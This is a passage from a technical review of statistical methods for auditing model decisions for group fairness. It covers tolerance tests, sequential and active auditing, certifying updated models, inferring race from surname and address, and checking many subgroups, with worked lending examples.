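In very large samples, the test has the opposite problem. With 100,000 people per group and acceptance rates of 50% and 49%, it would find a significant violation, although few people would object to a gap of 1 percentage point. Ferrara and colleagues propose replacing fixed thresholds with a test for zero gap, so that group size determines how large a gap must be to count as a violation. Their test accounts for sampling error, but it does not show whether a gap is large enough to matter.

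The auditor avoids both problems by choosing a tolerance and comparing the whole interval with it. Under Huang and Hooker's rule, the company passes if the interval lies entirely within the tolerance and fails if it lies entirely outside. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass. The table applies this rule with a tolerance of 5 points in either direction.

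| Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Gap and 95% interval, in points | Test for zero gap | Test against the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 38 of 100 | 12 (−1.7 to 25.7) | Not significant | Insufficient information |
| 500 of 1,000 | 380 of 1,000 | 12 (7.7 to 16.3) | Significant | Fail |
| 1,000 of 2,000 | 990 of 2,000 | 0.5 (−2.6 to 3.6) | Not significant | Pass |
| 50,000 of 100,000 | 49,000 of 100,000 | 1 (0.6 to 1.4) | Significant | Pass |

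The first and third samples give the same result in the test for zero gap, but only the third is evidence that the gap is small. (Huang and Hooker actually use a 90% interval, which is enough to keep the chance of wrongly passing a company to 5%. The verdicts in the table would be the same.)

The rule also works for ratios. A tolerance of 0.8 becomes a band from −0.223 to 0.223 for the logarithm of the ratio. With 1,000 people per group, the lender's interval of −0.375 to −0.174 crosses the edge of this band, so there is not enough information to tell whether the lender violates the tolerance. The same sample does show that the lender violates a 5-point tolerance for the gap.

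Anterior, a health technology company, used a similar rule to evaluate its own system for approving medical treatment. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) rejected equal approval rates as a goal, because medical need differs by age and sex, and compared error rates instead. They had 7,166 cases, and for most attributes the intervals were within their tolerance of 5 percentage points. The estimated difference for race and ethnicity was small, but they called that result inconclusive because there were too few cases. A test for zero gap would have given them no reason to treat race and ethnicity differently from the other attributes.

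Even with a tolerance, the auditor has to decide whether inconclusive data should count for or against the company. The auditor can pass the company unless the data show a violation, or fail it unless they show compliance. Singh and colleagues suggest the first approach for outside auditors, who want to be able to conclude that a model is unfair, and the second for a company checking its own model. Huang and Hooker think a regulator should make the company demonstrate compliance. This also gives the company a reason to provide more data, since a fair model is more likely to pass with a larger sample.

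Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, distinguish the formal finding of a violation from early screening. For a formal finding, they calculate a lower confidence bound, a value that the true gap exceeds with 95% confidence. Under the normal approximation, the lender's bound is 8.4 points with 1,000 people per group. That establishes a violation if the tolerance is 5 points. If the tolerance is 10 points, it establishes that a gap exists but not that it exceeds the tolerance. For screening, missing a real problem is worse than a false alarm, so they propose more sensitive tests that raise more false alarms near the tolerance. A screening result should lead to a larger sample rather than a penalty.

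Auditors should choose the tolerance, the measure and the sample size before looking at the data, whichever test they use. Otherwise they can pick the combination that gives the verdict they want. Testing many groups also produces false alarms unless auditors correct for the number of tests.

### Which people the sample represents

An interval describes the uncertainty about one population, and choosing a different population can change the result far more than sampling error does. Suppose the lender's 2,000 applicants come from a town with 10,000 adults in group A and 15,000 in group B. The lender requires a minimum income, which 4,000 people in A and 3,000 in B have, including all of the borrowers.

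| Population | Share of A with a loan | Share of B with a loan | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 50% | 38% | 0.76 |
| Residents who meet the income requirement | 12.5% | 12.7% | 0.99 |
| All adult residents | 5% | 2.5% | 0.51 |

The same 880 loans are close to parity when we compare eligible people but far from it when we compare residents. Singh and colleagues recommend comparing the people who will be subject to the model's predictions, such as loan applicants from the lender's area. This is the natural choice for judging the decision rule, because the lender doesn't turn down people who never apply. Comparing residents would also include people the lender discouraged from applying and people who didn't want a loan. Comparing eligible people assumes that the income requirement is legitimate, which may be the point in dispute.

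Sometimes the auditor has no sample of real applicants and sends the model invented ones. The measured gap then depends on the mix of invented applicants. The lender in the example looks only at payment records, so the gap will be zero if the auditor gives both groups the same mix of payment records. The auditor can estimate the gap among real applicants only if the invented applicants in each group resemble the real applicants in that group.

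If the auditor has every decision from last year, the gap for that year was exactly 12 points, with no sampling error. An interval is still useful for estimating how the same rule would treat similar applicants in future. In the experiments by Pitsiorlas and colleagues, a verdict applies only to the fixed pool of people they audit.

The sample should also exclude people in the model's training data, which a flexible model can partly memorise. If the lender's model had memorised who repaid, its gap in the training data would be 20 points, like a perfect predictor's, even if its gap among new applicants was 12. A model trained to satisfy parity can instead have almost no gap in the training data and a larger one among new applicants. The standard error does not account for either problem, because it assumes that the model was fixed before anyone drew the sample.

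Held-out data, which the developers set aside before training, avoid this. But these data usually come from the same source and period as the training data, so an auditor who wants to know how the lender treats this year's applicants still needs a sample of them.

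## How can an auditor use fewer queries, or certify a model that may be updated?

An auditor who fixes the sample size in advance has to guess how far the gap is from the tolerance. As the previous section showed, when the tolerance is 5 points, it takes more than ten times as many people to show that a gap of 7 points exceeds it as it does for a gap of 12. Sequential tests avoid the guess by checking the evidence after each query and stopping once it is clear. Active auditing saves queries by choosing the most informative ones. Neither method lets an auditor use a small sample to certify every model the lender might adopt later.

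### Stopping when the evidence is clear

An auditor who repeats an ordinary significance test as the data come in raises the risk of a false alarm. If a lender has no parity gap and the auditor runs a 5% test at five equally spaced points, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%.

Pitsiorlas and colleagues instead compare two explanations of the data after every query, one in which the gap is within the tolerance and one in which it is beyond it. The likelihood of a pair of acceptance rates is the probability of the observed decisions if those were the true rates. The audit goes as follows:

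1. Ask for the model's decision on a randomly chosen person and update the counts for that person's group.
2. Find the pair of rates with the highest likelihood among those whose gap is within the tolerance, and do the same for those whose gap is beyond it.
3. Declare a violation if the best explanation beyond the tolerance is at least 16 times as likely as the best one within it. Pass the model if the best explanation within the tolerance is at least 4.75 times as likely. Otherwise continue, up to a limit on queries.

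The two factors are 0.8/0.05 and 0.95/0.2. They correspond to a nominal 5% chance of failing a compliant model and a 20% chance of passing one that violates the tolerance.

Suppose the observed acceptance rates stay at 50% in A and 38% in B. Among pairs of rates that differ by at most the 5-point tolerance, the best fit is about 46.4% and 41.4%, and the likelihood ratio against that pair reaches 16 after about 550 people per group. If the observed rates were 50% and 43%, it would take almost 7,000 per group. The number of queries grows roughly with the inverse square of the amount by which the gap exceeds the tolerance, which is 7 points in the first case and 2 in the second.

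Pitsiorlas and colleagues tried this on neural networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, using the Adult data and ACS data from California. The protected attribute was sex, the tolerance was 5 points and the limit was 4,000 queries. They audited a larger and a smaller network on each dataset, 20 times each. The query counts are totals for both groups.

| Model | True parity gap | Average queries | Undecided runs | Average queries with logits |
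|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, larger network | 17.2 points | 191 | 0% | 77 |
| Adult, smaller network | 17.1 points | 215 | 0% | 75 |
| ACS, larger network | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 25% | 708 |
| ACS, smaller network | 8.9 points | 2,412 | 30% | 691 |

The Adult gaps are about 12 points from the tolerance and the ACS gaps about 4, so by the inverse-square rule, ACS should need eight or nine times as many queries. It actually needed eleven or twelve times as many. Individual runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 215 queries for the larger Adult network, more than the average. The ACS averages also include the undecided runs, which used all 4,000 queries. On the larger ACS network, runs that ended in a decision took about 1,800.

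With a fixed sample of 4,000, the auditor reached the right verdict on the two ACS networks in 20 and 19 of 20 runs. The sequential test scored 15 and 14, because Pitsiorlas and colleagues counted undecided runs as wrong. Across the two networks, it used about 40% fewer queries but reached no verdict in more than a quarter of runs.

All four networks in the table violated the tolerance, and the test did not pass any of them in any run. These runs therefore do not show how long the test takes to pass a compliant model. In the loan example, even if the observed rates were exactly 50% in both groups, the test would need about 620 people per group to pass the lender.

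The last column describes audits with access to logits, the numbers that a network computes before converting them into probabilities. These audits need far fewer queries, but they compare the groups' average logits instead of their acceptance rates, and they use a separate tolerance. Equal average logits do not guarantee equal acceptance rates, so these audits cannot establish whether a model satisfies statistical parity.

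### Tests with a guaranteed error rate

Pitsiorlas and colleagues do not claim that their test stays within its nominal error rates. The formulas for its two boundaries were derived for a test between two exactly specified hypotheses, but this test chooses the best-fitting rates under each hypothesis from the data.

Suppose a lender accepts 50% of each group, and the auditor asks about people from A and B alternately. With probability 1/16, the lender either accepts the first three people from A and refuses the first two from B, or does the reverse. In the first case, rates of 100% and 0% fit the data perfectly, with a likelihood of 1. The best rates within the tolerance are 63% and 58%, with a likelihood of 0.63³ × 0.42² = 0.044. The ratio is 23, so the auditor declares a violation. If the auditor applies the rule from the first query, a fair lender therefore fails about 6% of the time by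 the fifth person, and every later query is another chance to fail. Requiring a minimum number of queries would help, but it would not by itself guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a test that does have a guarantee. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and looks at people in pairs, one from each group. Before seeing each pair of decisions, the auditor chooses a stake λ between −1 and 1. The new wealth is the old wealth times

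1 + λ(D_A − D_B).

If the acceptance rates are equal, this factor averages 1 whatever the stake, so no betting strategy makes the wealth grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is then at most α. An auditor who declares a violation when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however often they check and whenever they stop.

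Suppose the auditor in the lender example always bets a quarter of the current wealth that the lender favors group A. The wealth rises by a quarter when the lender accepts the person from A and refuses the one from B, which happens for 31% of pairs. It falls by a quarter in the opposite case, which happens for 19%, and otherwise stays the same. The wealth typically grows by about 1.5% per pair and reaches 20 after about 206 pairs. A real auditor does not know the best stake, so Chugg and colleagues adjust it using the results so far.

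That method tests for zero gap, but Chugg and colleagues also extend it to test whether the gap exceeds a tolerance. One way is to subtract 0.05 from the difference before each bet and put half the starting wealth on A being favoured and half on B. With the best constant stake, the auditor would need about 740 pairs to show that the lender exceeds a 5-point tolerance. The likelihood-ratio test needed about 550, so the guarantee requires about a third more queries here.

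If the auditor's wealth does not grow, that is not evidence that the lender complies. To certify with the same guarantee that the lender complies, the auditor would have to bet against the opposite hypothesis, that the gap exceeds the tolerance.

In the procedure's last step, an auditor who has run out of queries draws a random number to decide the result. If the wealth against a model has reached 10, the model fails with a probability of 50%. This preserves the guarantee, but a company could reasonably object to failing an audit because of a random draw.

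### Choosing informative queries

Sequential tests still use randomly chosen people. An auditor who knows what kind of rule the lender uses can choose whom to ask about and need far fewer queries. Suppose the lender accepts everyone at or above some cutoff on a score from 1 to 1,000, and the auditor has the scores of all applicants in both groups. Asking about an applicant with a score near 500 rules out about half of the possible cutoffs. Ten queries chosen this way identify the cutoff, and the auditor can then calculate the parity gap exactly. With random sampling, the auditor needs about 770 people per group to estimate the gap to within 5 percentage points.

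Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, generalise this idea to any finite class of models that the auditor knows to include the lender's. The auditor keeps a list of all models in the class that agree with the answers so far, and chooses each query to minimise the number of further queries needed in the worst case. The auditor stops when the parity gaps of the remaining models differ by at most 2ε, and reports the midpoint of their range, which must be within ε of the true gap. The audit can end well before only one model is left.

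No deterministic method needs fewer queries in the worst case than Yan and Zhang's, but finding the best query is computationally intractable, so they also give a practical randomised version. For a margin of error ε, random sampling needs on the order of 1/ε² queries, whatever the class of models. For some linear rules with d features, active methods need only on the order of d log(1/ε). With ten features and a margin of 1 percentage point, that is about 46 queries instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

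These savings depend on the auditor being right about the class. Suppose the lender uses a cutoff of 600 but also refuses everyone from one district, where most residents belong to B. An auditor who assumes there is only a cutoff, and happens not to ask about anyone from that district, will find the cutoff but miss part of the gap. Estimating the gap from a random sample avoids this problem because it doesn't require an assumption about the class.

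Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2024), in *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, dropped the assumption that the auditor knows the model class. Their method approximates the model as a weighted sum of simple patterns in the features and uses queries to estimate the largest weights. For statistical parity, it needs on the order of (1/ε²) log(1/δ) queries, ignoring smaller factors, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. The number of queries grows with precision at least as fast as it does for random sampling, although the method had smaller errors than existing auditors in their experiments.

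The most recent method, ALeBi (Ajarra and Basu, 2026, *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*), again needs a known class. The auditor sends the company one person from each group and receives only the difference between the two decisions. After 1,000 queries, ALeBi generally had a much smaller error than random sampling or an attempt to reconstruct the model, except where the reconstruction was exact. For comparison, an estimate from a random sample of 1,000 people split equally between two groups can have a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

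On the COMPAS data, ALeBi's error was 0.002 percentage points, compared with 0.005 for Yan and Zhang's method. That is more precision than an auditor needs, and the figure does not seem typical. Another experiment on COMPAS tested a version of ALeBi designed to withstand false answers. Its error was 1.9 points when the company answered honestly and 2.1 points when the company could falsify each answer with a probability of 40%. The reconstruction method's error rose from zero to 7.4 points under the same conditions.

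Ajarra and Basu also designed these paired queries to protect the company's model from copying. The protection is partial, because a difference of 1 or −1 reveals both decisions. For random pairs of the lender's applicants, this would happen half the time.

*Audit Me If You Can* (2026) applies active auditing to language models that detect hate speech or guess people's professions from their biographies. It reports a substantial reduction in queries, but it measures differences between groups in AUC rather than in acceptance rates.

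### One model or every possible replacement

The sample size needed to estimate one fixed model's gap does not depend on the model's complexity. The Hoeffding formula in the previous section gives the same number for a single cutoff and a large neural network.

The problem is harder if the lender may change the model after the audit. In an example adapted from Yan and Zhang, a lender refuses everyone in one group, and its class of models allows any combination of decisions about the 2,000 people in the other. The auditor asks for the decisions on 1,000 of these people, chosen at random, and estimates the gap accurately. The lender can then switch to a model that keeps those 1,000 decisions but changes the other 1,000, moving the gap by up to 50 percentage points.

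Their active method can rule this out. It keeps querying until *every* model in the class that agrees with the answers has nearly the same gap, so the lender may switch to any of those models without invalidating the estimate. However, this may leave the lender little freedom to update. In the cutoff example, ten answers fix the cutoff completely, so the lender may not change it at all.

Ajarra and Basu relax this in their January 2026 paper on model updates. The new model can make different individual decisions from the old one, as long as it has the same parity gap. The lender tells the auditor which class of models it may switch to, and the auditor searches that class for models that meet this condition. A weak audit has to find one such model, and a strong audit has to find them all.

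If the class is finite, the sample size follows from a short calculation. The previous section's bound on the chance of an error of ε or more, 4exp(−nε²/2), covers one model. For N models tested on the same sample, the probability that at least one estimate is off by that much is at most N times as large. Setting this equal to δ gives

n = (2/ε²) ln(4N/δ).

For a margin of 5 points with 95% confidence, an auditor needs 3,506 people per group for one model, 9,032 for 1,000 possible models, and about 14,600 for a million. The auditor needs the extra people because the lender might otherwise choose, from many candidates, a model that happens to look fair on the auditor's sample. Ajarra and Basu derive a sample-size bound of this form with larger constants.

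### The SP dimension

Counting models does not work for an infinite class, such as linear rules or neural networks with adjustable weights, so an auditor instead considers how many different combinations of decisions the class can produce. A class shatters a set of people if, for every possible combination of decisions about them, some model in the class makes those decisions. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Cutoffs on a score have VC dimension 1, because no cutoff can accept the lower-scoring of two people and refuse the higher-scoring one.

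Ajarra and Basu argue that an auditor of statistical parity does not need to distinguish all these combinations. Accepting everyone and refusing everyone both give a gap of zero, for example. They propose an "SP dimension" that counts only combinations that treat the groups differently. For straight-line rules and three people, it reduces the eight combinations to five. They state that a weak audit requires at least on the order of SP/ε² people, and that the order of

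(1/ε²) × max(log(1/δ), SP × log(1/ε))

is enough, leaving out constants and the balance between the groups. They also conclude that a weak audit is possible only if the SP dimension is finite.

Much of this lacks a valid proof. A central lemma states that a shattered set of the largest possible size must include people from both groups. One counterexample is the class of models that refuse everyone except ten particular people in B, about whom they can make any combination of decisions. The largest shattered set is those ten people, all of them in B. The proof assumes that one can change the decision about a person in A while leaving the other decisions alone, which this class does not allow. The lemma fails even for simple cutoffs, whose largest shattered sets contain only one person.

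The proof of the lower bound and the proof that nobody can audit a class with infinite VC dimension both rely on this lemma. Even if the lemma were true, the argument for the lower bound would give only a bound of order 1/ε, not 1/ε². The paper's two definitions also give different counts for its own example, one eight combinations and the other five. The SP dimension is therefore not yet a reliable guide to sample size, although the bound for finite classes is sound.

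An auditor can rely on one sample to give an accurate gap for every model in a class only if the class has finite VC dimension. Suppose group B consists of 20,000 people, the class shatters all of them, and the auditor samples 1,000. The lender can adopt a model that refuses those 1,000 and accepts the other 19,000, so the sample shows an acceptance rate of 0% in B when the true rate is 95%. If the VC dimension is infinite, there are cases like this for every sample size, because the class shatters arbitrarily large sets and at least half of each set must be in one of the two groups. If the VC dimension is a finite number d, standard learning theory results show that on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² people per group are enough.

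For large models, this guarantee requires too much data to be useful. A neural network with a million weights can have a VC dimension of a million or more, and d/ε² is then at least 400 million for a margin of 5 points. Ajarra and Basu avoided this problem in their experiments by drawing a limited number of candidate models from each class. With 1,000 labelled people, their estimates of the gap were off by 2.3 points on COMPAS and 0.8 points on a set of student results. In two of the experiments, only 7.5% and 12.5% of the candidates had about the same gap as the original model, so most updates would have changed the result of the audit.

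Auditing each new version separately, with people sampled after the lender has chosen it, usually takes far fewer queries. The auditor can also keep testing new decisions as they arrive, since Chugg and colleagues' method allows for changes in the model and the population. Without such follow-up, an audit result applies only to the version the auditor queried.

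## What if group membership is unknown, or there are many groups?

An auditor who does not know which groups a lender's applicants belong to can estimate the parity gap from clues such as surname and address. The estimate may be far too high or too low, depending on how the lender treats neighbours from different groups. The main difficulty with many groups is that some small ones will show large gaps in a sample by chance, even if the lender treats every group alike.

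### Inferring race from surname and address

US lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race, except for mortgages, but regulators still have to check car loans and credit cards for discrimination. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, has therefore inferred race with a method known as Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. The method uses two census tables, one showing the racial make-up of people with each common surname and the other that of each neighbourhood. For a person with surname s who lives in place z, the probability of belonging to group g is

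P(G = g | s, z) ∝ P(s | G = g) × P(G = g | z),

where ∝ means that one rescales the results so that they add up to 1 across groups. As *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) explains, the formula assumes that surname and address are independent among people of the same race.

The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) gives the figures for an example. About 73% of people named Smith are non-Hispanic white, compared with 67% of all US adults. Suppose a Smith lives in a neighbourhood where 20% of adults are white. With just two categories, white and not white, we can write the formula in terms of odds:

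(0.73/0.27) × (0.20/0.80) ÷ (0.67/0.33) = 0.33.

The probability that this person is white is 0.33/1.33, or 25%. Dividing by the national odds avoids counting the national share of white people twice, since the surname figure already reflects it. The full method uses six categories. For someone named Diaz in ZIP code 90403, *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) reports an 81% probability of being Hispanic and a 13% probability of being white.

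The independence assumption can fail. For example, Vietnamese surnames are much more common among Asian Americans in some cities than in others. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) uses state voter files, which show how common each surname is in each place, to adjust the probabilities.

The CFPB tested its method on 190,435 mortgage applicants who had reported their race. A randomly chosen Black applicant had a higher estimated probability of being Black than a randomly chosen applicant of another race 95% of the time. For American Indian and Alaska Native applicants, the figure was 68%. The method also estimated that 7.5% of applicants were Black, while 6.2% had reported being Black, perhaps because mortgage applicants are more often white than the general adult population the census describes. The test left out 12% of the original applications, nearly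 always because the surname was not on the census list, which omits rare surnames, including many minority ones.

### Why good guesses can give a bad estimate of the gap

The CFPB used inferred race in a case against a car lender that led to a $98 million payment. Critics objected that the method exaggerates disparities. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows when this happens. It compares a common shortcut, assigning each person to a group if their probability of membership is above some threshold, with using the probabilities as weights, as the CFPB did.

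Suppose the lender's 2,000 applicants live in two districts. North has 700 applicants from A and 300 from B, and South has 300 from A and 700 from B. The auditor knows these totals and each applicant's district, but not their group. In each row of the table, the lender accepts 500 people from A and 380 from B, so the true gap is always 12 points.

| Treatment of B within each district | Accepted in North (A, B) | Accepted in South (A, B) | Gap using likeliest group | Gap using weights |
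|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as A | 59%, 59% | 29%, 29% | 30 points | 12 points |
| Worse than A | 50%, 38% | 50%, 38% | 4.8 points | 1.9 points |
| Better than A | 65%, 75% | 15%, 22% | 48 points | 19.2 points |

An auditor who assigns everyone to their most likely group counts all of North as A and all of South as B. In the first row, the auditor therefore compares 59% with 29%. The 300 members of B who live in North have a high acceptance rate, but the auditor counts them as members of A. In the second row, the same method hides most of the gap, because the districts have similar acceptance rates and the lender discriminates within them.

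With weights, each applicant in North counts as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 of a person in B. In the first row, A's estimated acceptance rate is 0.7 × 59% + 0.3 × 29% = 50%, which is correct. Chen and colleagues proved that the error of this estimate depends only on how the lender treats the groups within each place. For two groups, their result is equivalent to

weighted gap = true gap − average of [P(A | z) P(B | z) / (P(A) P(B))] × (gap within z),

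where the average is over all applicants. The factor in square brackets is 0.21/0.25 = 0.84 in both districts. In the second row, the gap within each district is 12 points, so the weighted gap is 12 − 0.84 × 12 = 1.9 points.

The weights are therefore exactly right if people with the same clues have the same chance of acceptance, whatever their group. An auditor can ensure this for a computer model by predicting group membership from all the model's inputs, but that prediction requires a separate dataset that records both the inputs and people's groups.

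Chen and colleagues found both kinds of error when they tested the methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, inferring race only from the applicant's census tract. Assigning people to groups exaggerated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while using weights understated them. Most applicants lived in tracts where white people had a higher approval rate than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, as in the second row of the table. The exaggeration grew with the threshold for assigning someone to a group. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% also increased the share of applicants left unassigned from 6.5% to 63%.

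Surnames can help to correct the weighted estimate. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, assume that surname is unrelated to the decision among people who share the same race, place and other recorded characteristics. Suppose 90% of people with one surname in a district belong to A, and 50% of people with another do. If the lender accepts 50% of A and 38% of B there, it accepts 48.8% of people with the first surname and 44% of people with the second. Dividing this 4.8-point difference by the 40-point difference in group membership gives the gap between the acceptance rates of A and B, 4.8/0.4 = 12 points. In a test on party registration in North Carolina, this approach reduced the error by up to 84%. It would fail if, for instance, a loan officer reacted to the surname itself.

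### The range of gaps that the data allow

Without an assumption of this kind, collecting more of the same data will not reveal the gap. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) consider an auditor with two datasets, one linking clues to decisions and the other linking clues to groups. They show that the auditor can only work out a range for the gap unless the clues always determine either the group or the decision.

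Among people with clues z, let a be the share who belong to A and r the share whom the lender accepts. The share who belong to A *and* get a loan must then be between max(0, a + r − 1) and min(a, r). In the first row of the table, the lender makes 590 loans in North. Only 300 applicants there belong to B, so at least 290 of the loans went to A, and possibly all 590. In South, A received between 0 and 290 of the 290 loans. Altogether, A received between 290 and 880 of the 880 loans, so the parity gap is between −30 and 88 points, and the lender could be favouring either group.

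Better clues to group membership narrow the range. Suppose surname and address divide the applicants into two sets of 1,000, one of them 95% A and the other 95% B, and the lender accepts 500 people from the first set and 380 from the second. Between 450 and 550 of the accepted applicants are then from A, so A's acceptance rate is between 2 and 22 percentage points higher than B's. The lender therefore favours A, but even guesses that are right 95% of the time leave a range 20 points wide, and sampling error adds further uncertainty.

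Kallus and colleagues tried the method on a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both to infer race. Every range contained the true gap, but the ranges were wide and all included zero. Requiring the results to change smoothly with income narrowed them only slightly. The ranges were much narrower in a second study, on doses of the drug warfarin, where genetic data predicted race well.

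The extreme values in these ranges are often implausible. A gap of 88 points would mean that the lender refused everyone in B. An auditor can narrow the range by assuming a limit on the gap within each place. If that gap is at most 10 points in either direction, then by the formula for the weighted gap, the true gap in the first row is between 3.6 and 20.4 points. The auditor should report the assumed limit along with the range, because the data cannot confirm the limit.

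### Adding a small sample with known groups

If some applicants state their group, the auditor can estimate the gap within each place instead of assuming a limit. The correction to add to the weighted gap is the average, over the applicants who stated their group, of

(M − P(A | z)) × (D − r) / (P(A) P(B)),

where M is 1 for members of A and 0 for everyone else, and r is the acceptance rate among people with the same clues.

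Suppose 200 randomly chosen applicants state their group. From the lender's decisions on these applicants alone, the auditor could estimate the lender's gap to within about 14 percentage points. The auditor could also use these applicants to correct a weighted estimate from a very large number of applicants. This reduces the margin of error to about 6 points if the clues to group membership are right 95% of the time, but only to about 12 points if the two districts are the only clue.

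*Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) also combines a small labelled subset with inferred probabilities, and uses them to train models as well as to measure disparities. Its method kept the disparity below the chosen limit in all nine simulated experiments. Models trained on the labelled subset alone usually exceeded the limit on average, especially when the data had many features.

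The applicants who state their group have to be representative of that group. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) points out that labels may be missing more often for some groups than for others. This alone does not bias the parity gap, because each group's acceptance rate stays the same if a random part of the group is missing. The measured gap is biased if the decision affects who states their group. Suppose everyone in A does, but in B only 80% of accepted applicants and 50% of refused applicants do. The auditor then sees 304 acceptances and 310 refusals in B, an acceptance rate of 49.5%, and the 12-point gap almost disappears.

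### Parity for each attribute but not for combinations

Even with complete labels, checking one attribute at a time can miss severe discrimination. Suppose a lender has 250 applicants in each of four combinations of sex and race, and accepts them as follows.

| | Race A | Race B | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Women | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

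A lender can satisfy statistical parity exactly by sex and by race while refusing every man of race B and every woman of race A. The problem predates machine learning. Mitchell and colleagues cite Kimberlé Crenshaw's work on failed lawsuits by black women in the United States. The women could not establish sex discrimination, because white women had not suffered it, or race discrimination, because black men had not.

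Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, proposed checking a large collection of subgroups at once. Their version of statistical parity requires that, for every subgroup g in the collection,

P(g) × |P(D = 1 | g) − P(D = 1)| ≤ γ,

where P(g) is the subgroup's share of the population and γ is the tolerance. In the table, each combination makes up a quarter of the applicants and is 50 points from the overall acceptance rate, so the violation is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

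Weighting by size lets an auditor estimate the violations for all subgroups from one reasonably sized sample, since a subgroup with hardly any members in the sample has little effect. But the weights also permit severe discrimination against small groups. If a lender refuses everyone in a subgroup that makes up 1% of applicants, and accepts 50% of applicants overall, the violation is only 0.005. A subgroup that makes up 20% of applicants and has an acceptance rate of 45% has a violation of 0.01, twice as large. An auditor concerned about a particular small group should therefore also test it separately, without the weight.

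### Why searching every subgroup is hard

The number of possible subgroups grows exponentially with the number of attributes. If a subgroup's description can require, exclude or ignore each of 10 yes-or-no attributes, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible descriptions, such as "women over 40 who were born abroad". With 20 attributes there are about 3.5 billion.

Kearns and colleagues proved that there is no general shortcut unless there is also one for a well-known problem in machine learning, called weak agnostic learning. This is the problem of finding a rule that predicts a set of labels better than chance when no available rule need predict them perfectly. The connection is easiest to see if the lender accepts exactly half of all applicants. Suppose we use membership of a subgroup to predict the decision, guessing that members get loans and everyone else does not. The share of correct guesses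 is

½ + 2 × P(g) × (P(D = 1 | g) − ½).

The last part is twice the subgroup's violation, positive if the lender favours the subgroup and negative if it disfavours it. For the men of race A in the table, the guess is right for the 250 members and for the 500 people in other subgroups whom the lender refuses. That is 75% of applicants, or ½ + 2 × 0.125. Membership of a subgroup with a large violation is thus a good predictor of the lender's decisions or of their opposite. Finding such a predictor is computationally hard in the worst case, even when the search is limited to simple kinds of rule.

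Auditors can still find real violations despite worst-case hardness. Kearns and colleagues searched with ordinary learning algorithms, which often work well in practice. An auditor can use new data to confirm any violation the search finds, but a search that finds nothing may have missed one. An auditor who cares about only a few dozen combinations of sex, race and age can check each one directly.

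### Why the largest of many gaps is too large

Checking each combination can show large gaps that are due only to sampling error. Suppose a lender accepts 50% of every group, and an auditor samples 100 people from each of 40 groups. Each estimated acceptance rate has a standard error of 5 points. On average, the highest of the 40 estimates will be about 61% and the lowest about 39%, a gap of about 22 points even though the true rates are equal. With 1,000 people per group, the gap would still be about 7 points.

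The simplest remedy is to use one sample to find the groups with the largest gap and a second sample to measure it. The second estimate is not inflated, because the auditor picked the groups without using the second sample. However, this needs more data.

Shrinkage uses a single sample and moves each group's estimate towards the average. It builds on the correction by Lum, Zhang and Bower described earlier, which subtracts the variance due to sampling from the observed variance between groups. Suppose the 40 rates have a standard deviation of about 7.1 points, a variance of 50. Sampling error accounts for 5² = 25 of this, so the true variance is about 25. Half of the observed variance is noise, so shrinkage halves each group's distance from the average. If the average is 50%, a group with an observed rate of 34% gets an estimate of 42%.

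Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it can hide a real problem in one group. It affects small groups most, because their rates are the noisiest, so a small minority that the lender treats badly may look close to average. Auditors should therefore publish the original estimates and intervals too.

### Limiting false alarms

If the auditor only wants to know which groups differ from a benchmark, the main risk is false alarms. With 40 independent tests at the 5% level and no true gaps, the auditor should expect two false alarms and has an 87% chance of at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.00125 here. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, but it misses many real gaps.

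The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected *proportion* of false alarms among the groups that the auditor flags:

1. Calculate a p-value for each of the m groups and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m.
3. Flag the groups with the k smallest p-values.

Suppose the four smallest of the 40 p-values are 0.0004, 0.0019, 0.0031 and 0.012, and the rest are above 0.05. The first four limits are 0.00125, 0.0025, 0.00375 and 0.005, so the procedure flags the first three groups, while Bonferroni would flag only the first.

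The usual guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a certain way. Subgroups such as "women" and "women under 25" share members, so their tests are not independent. A stricter version, which works for any kind of dependence, divides the 0.05 by 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/m for m groups. This sum is about 4.3 for 40 groups.

### The empirical-likelihood method

The certification procedure by Tang and colleagues issues a certificate if a test finds no significant disparity, and it can also flag individual groups. It uses empirical likelihood, which tests a hypothesis by measuring how unevenly the people in the sample would have to be weighted for the hypothesis to hold.

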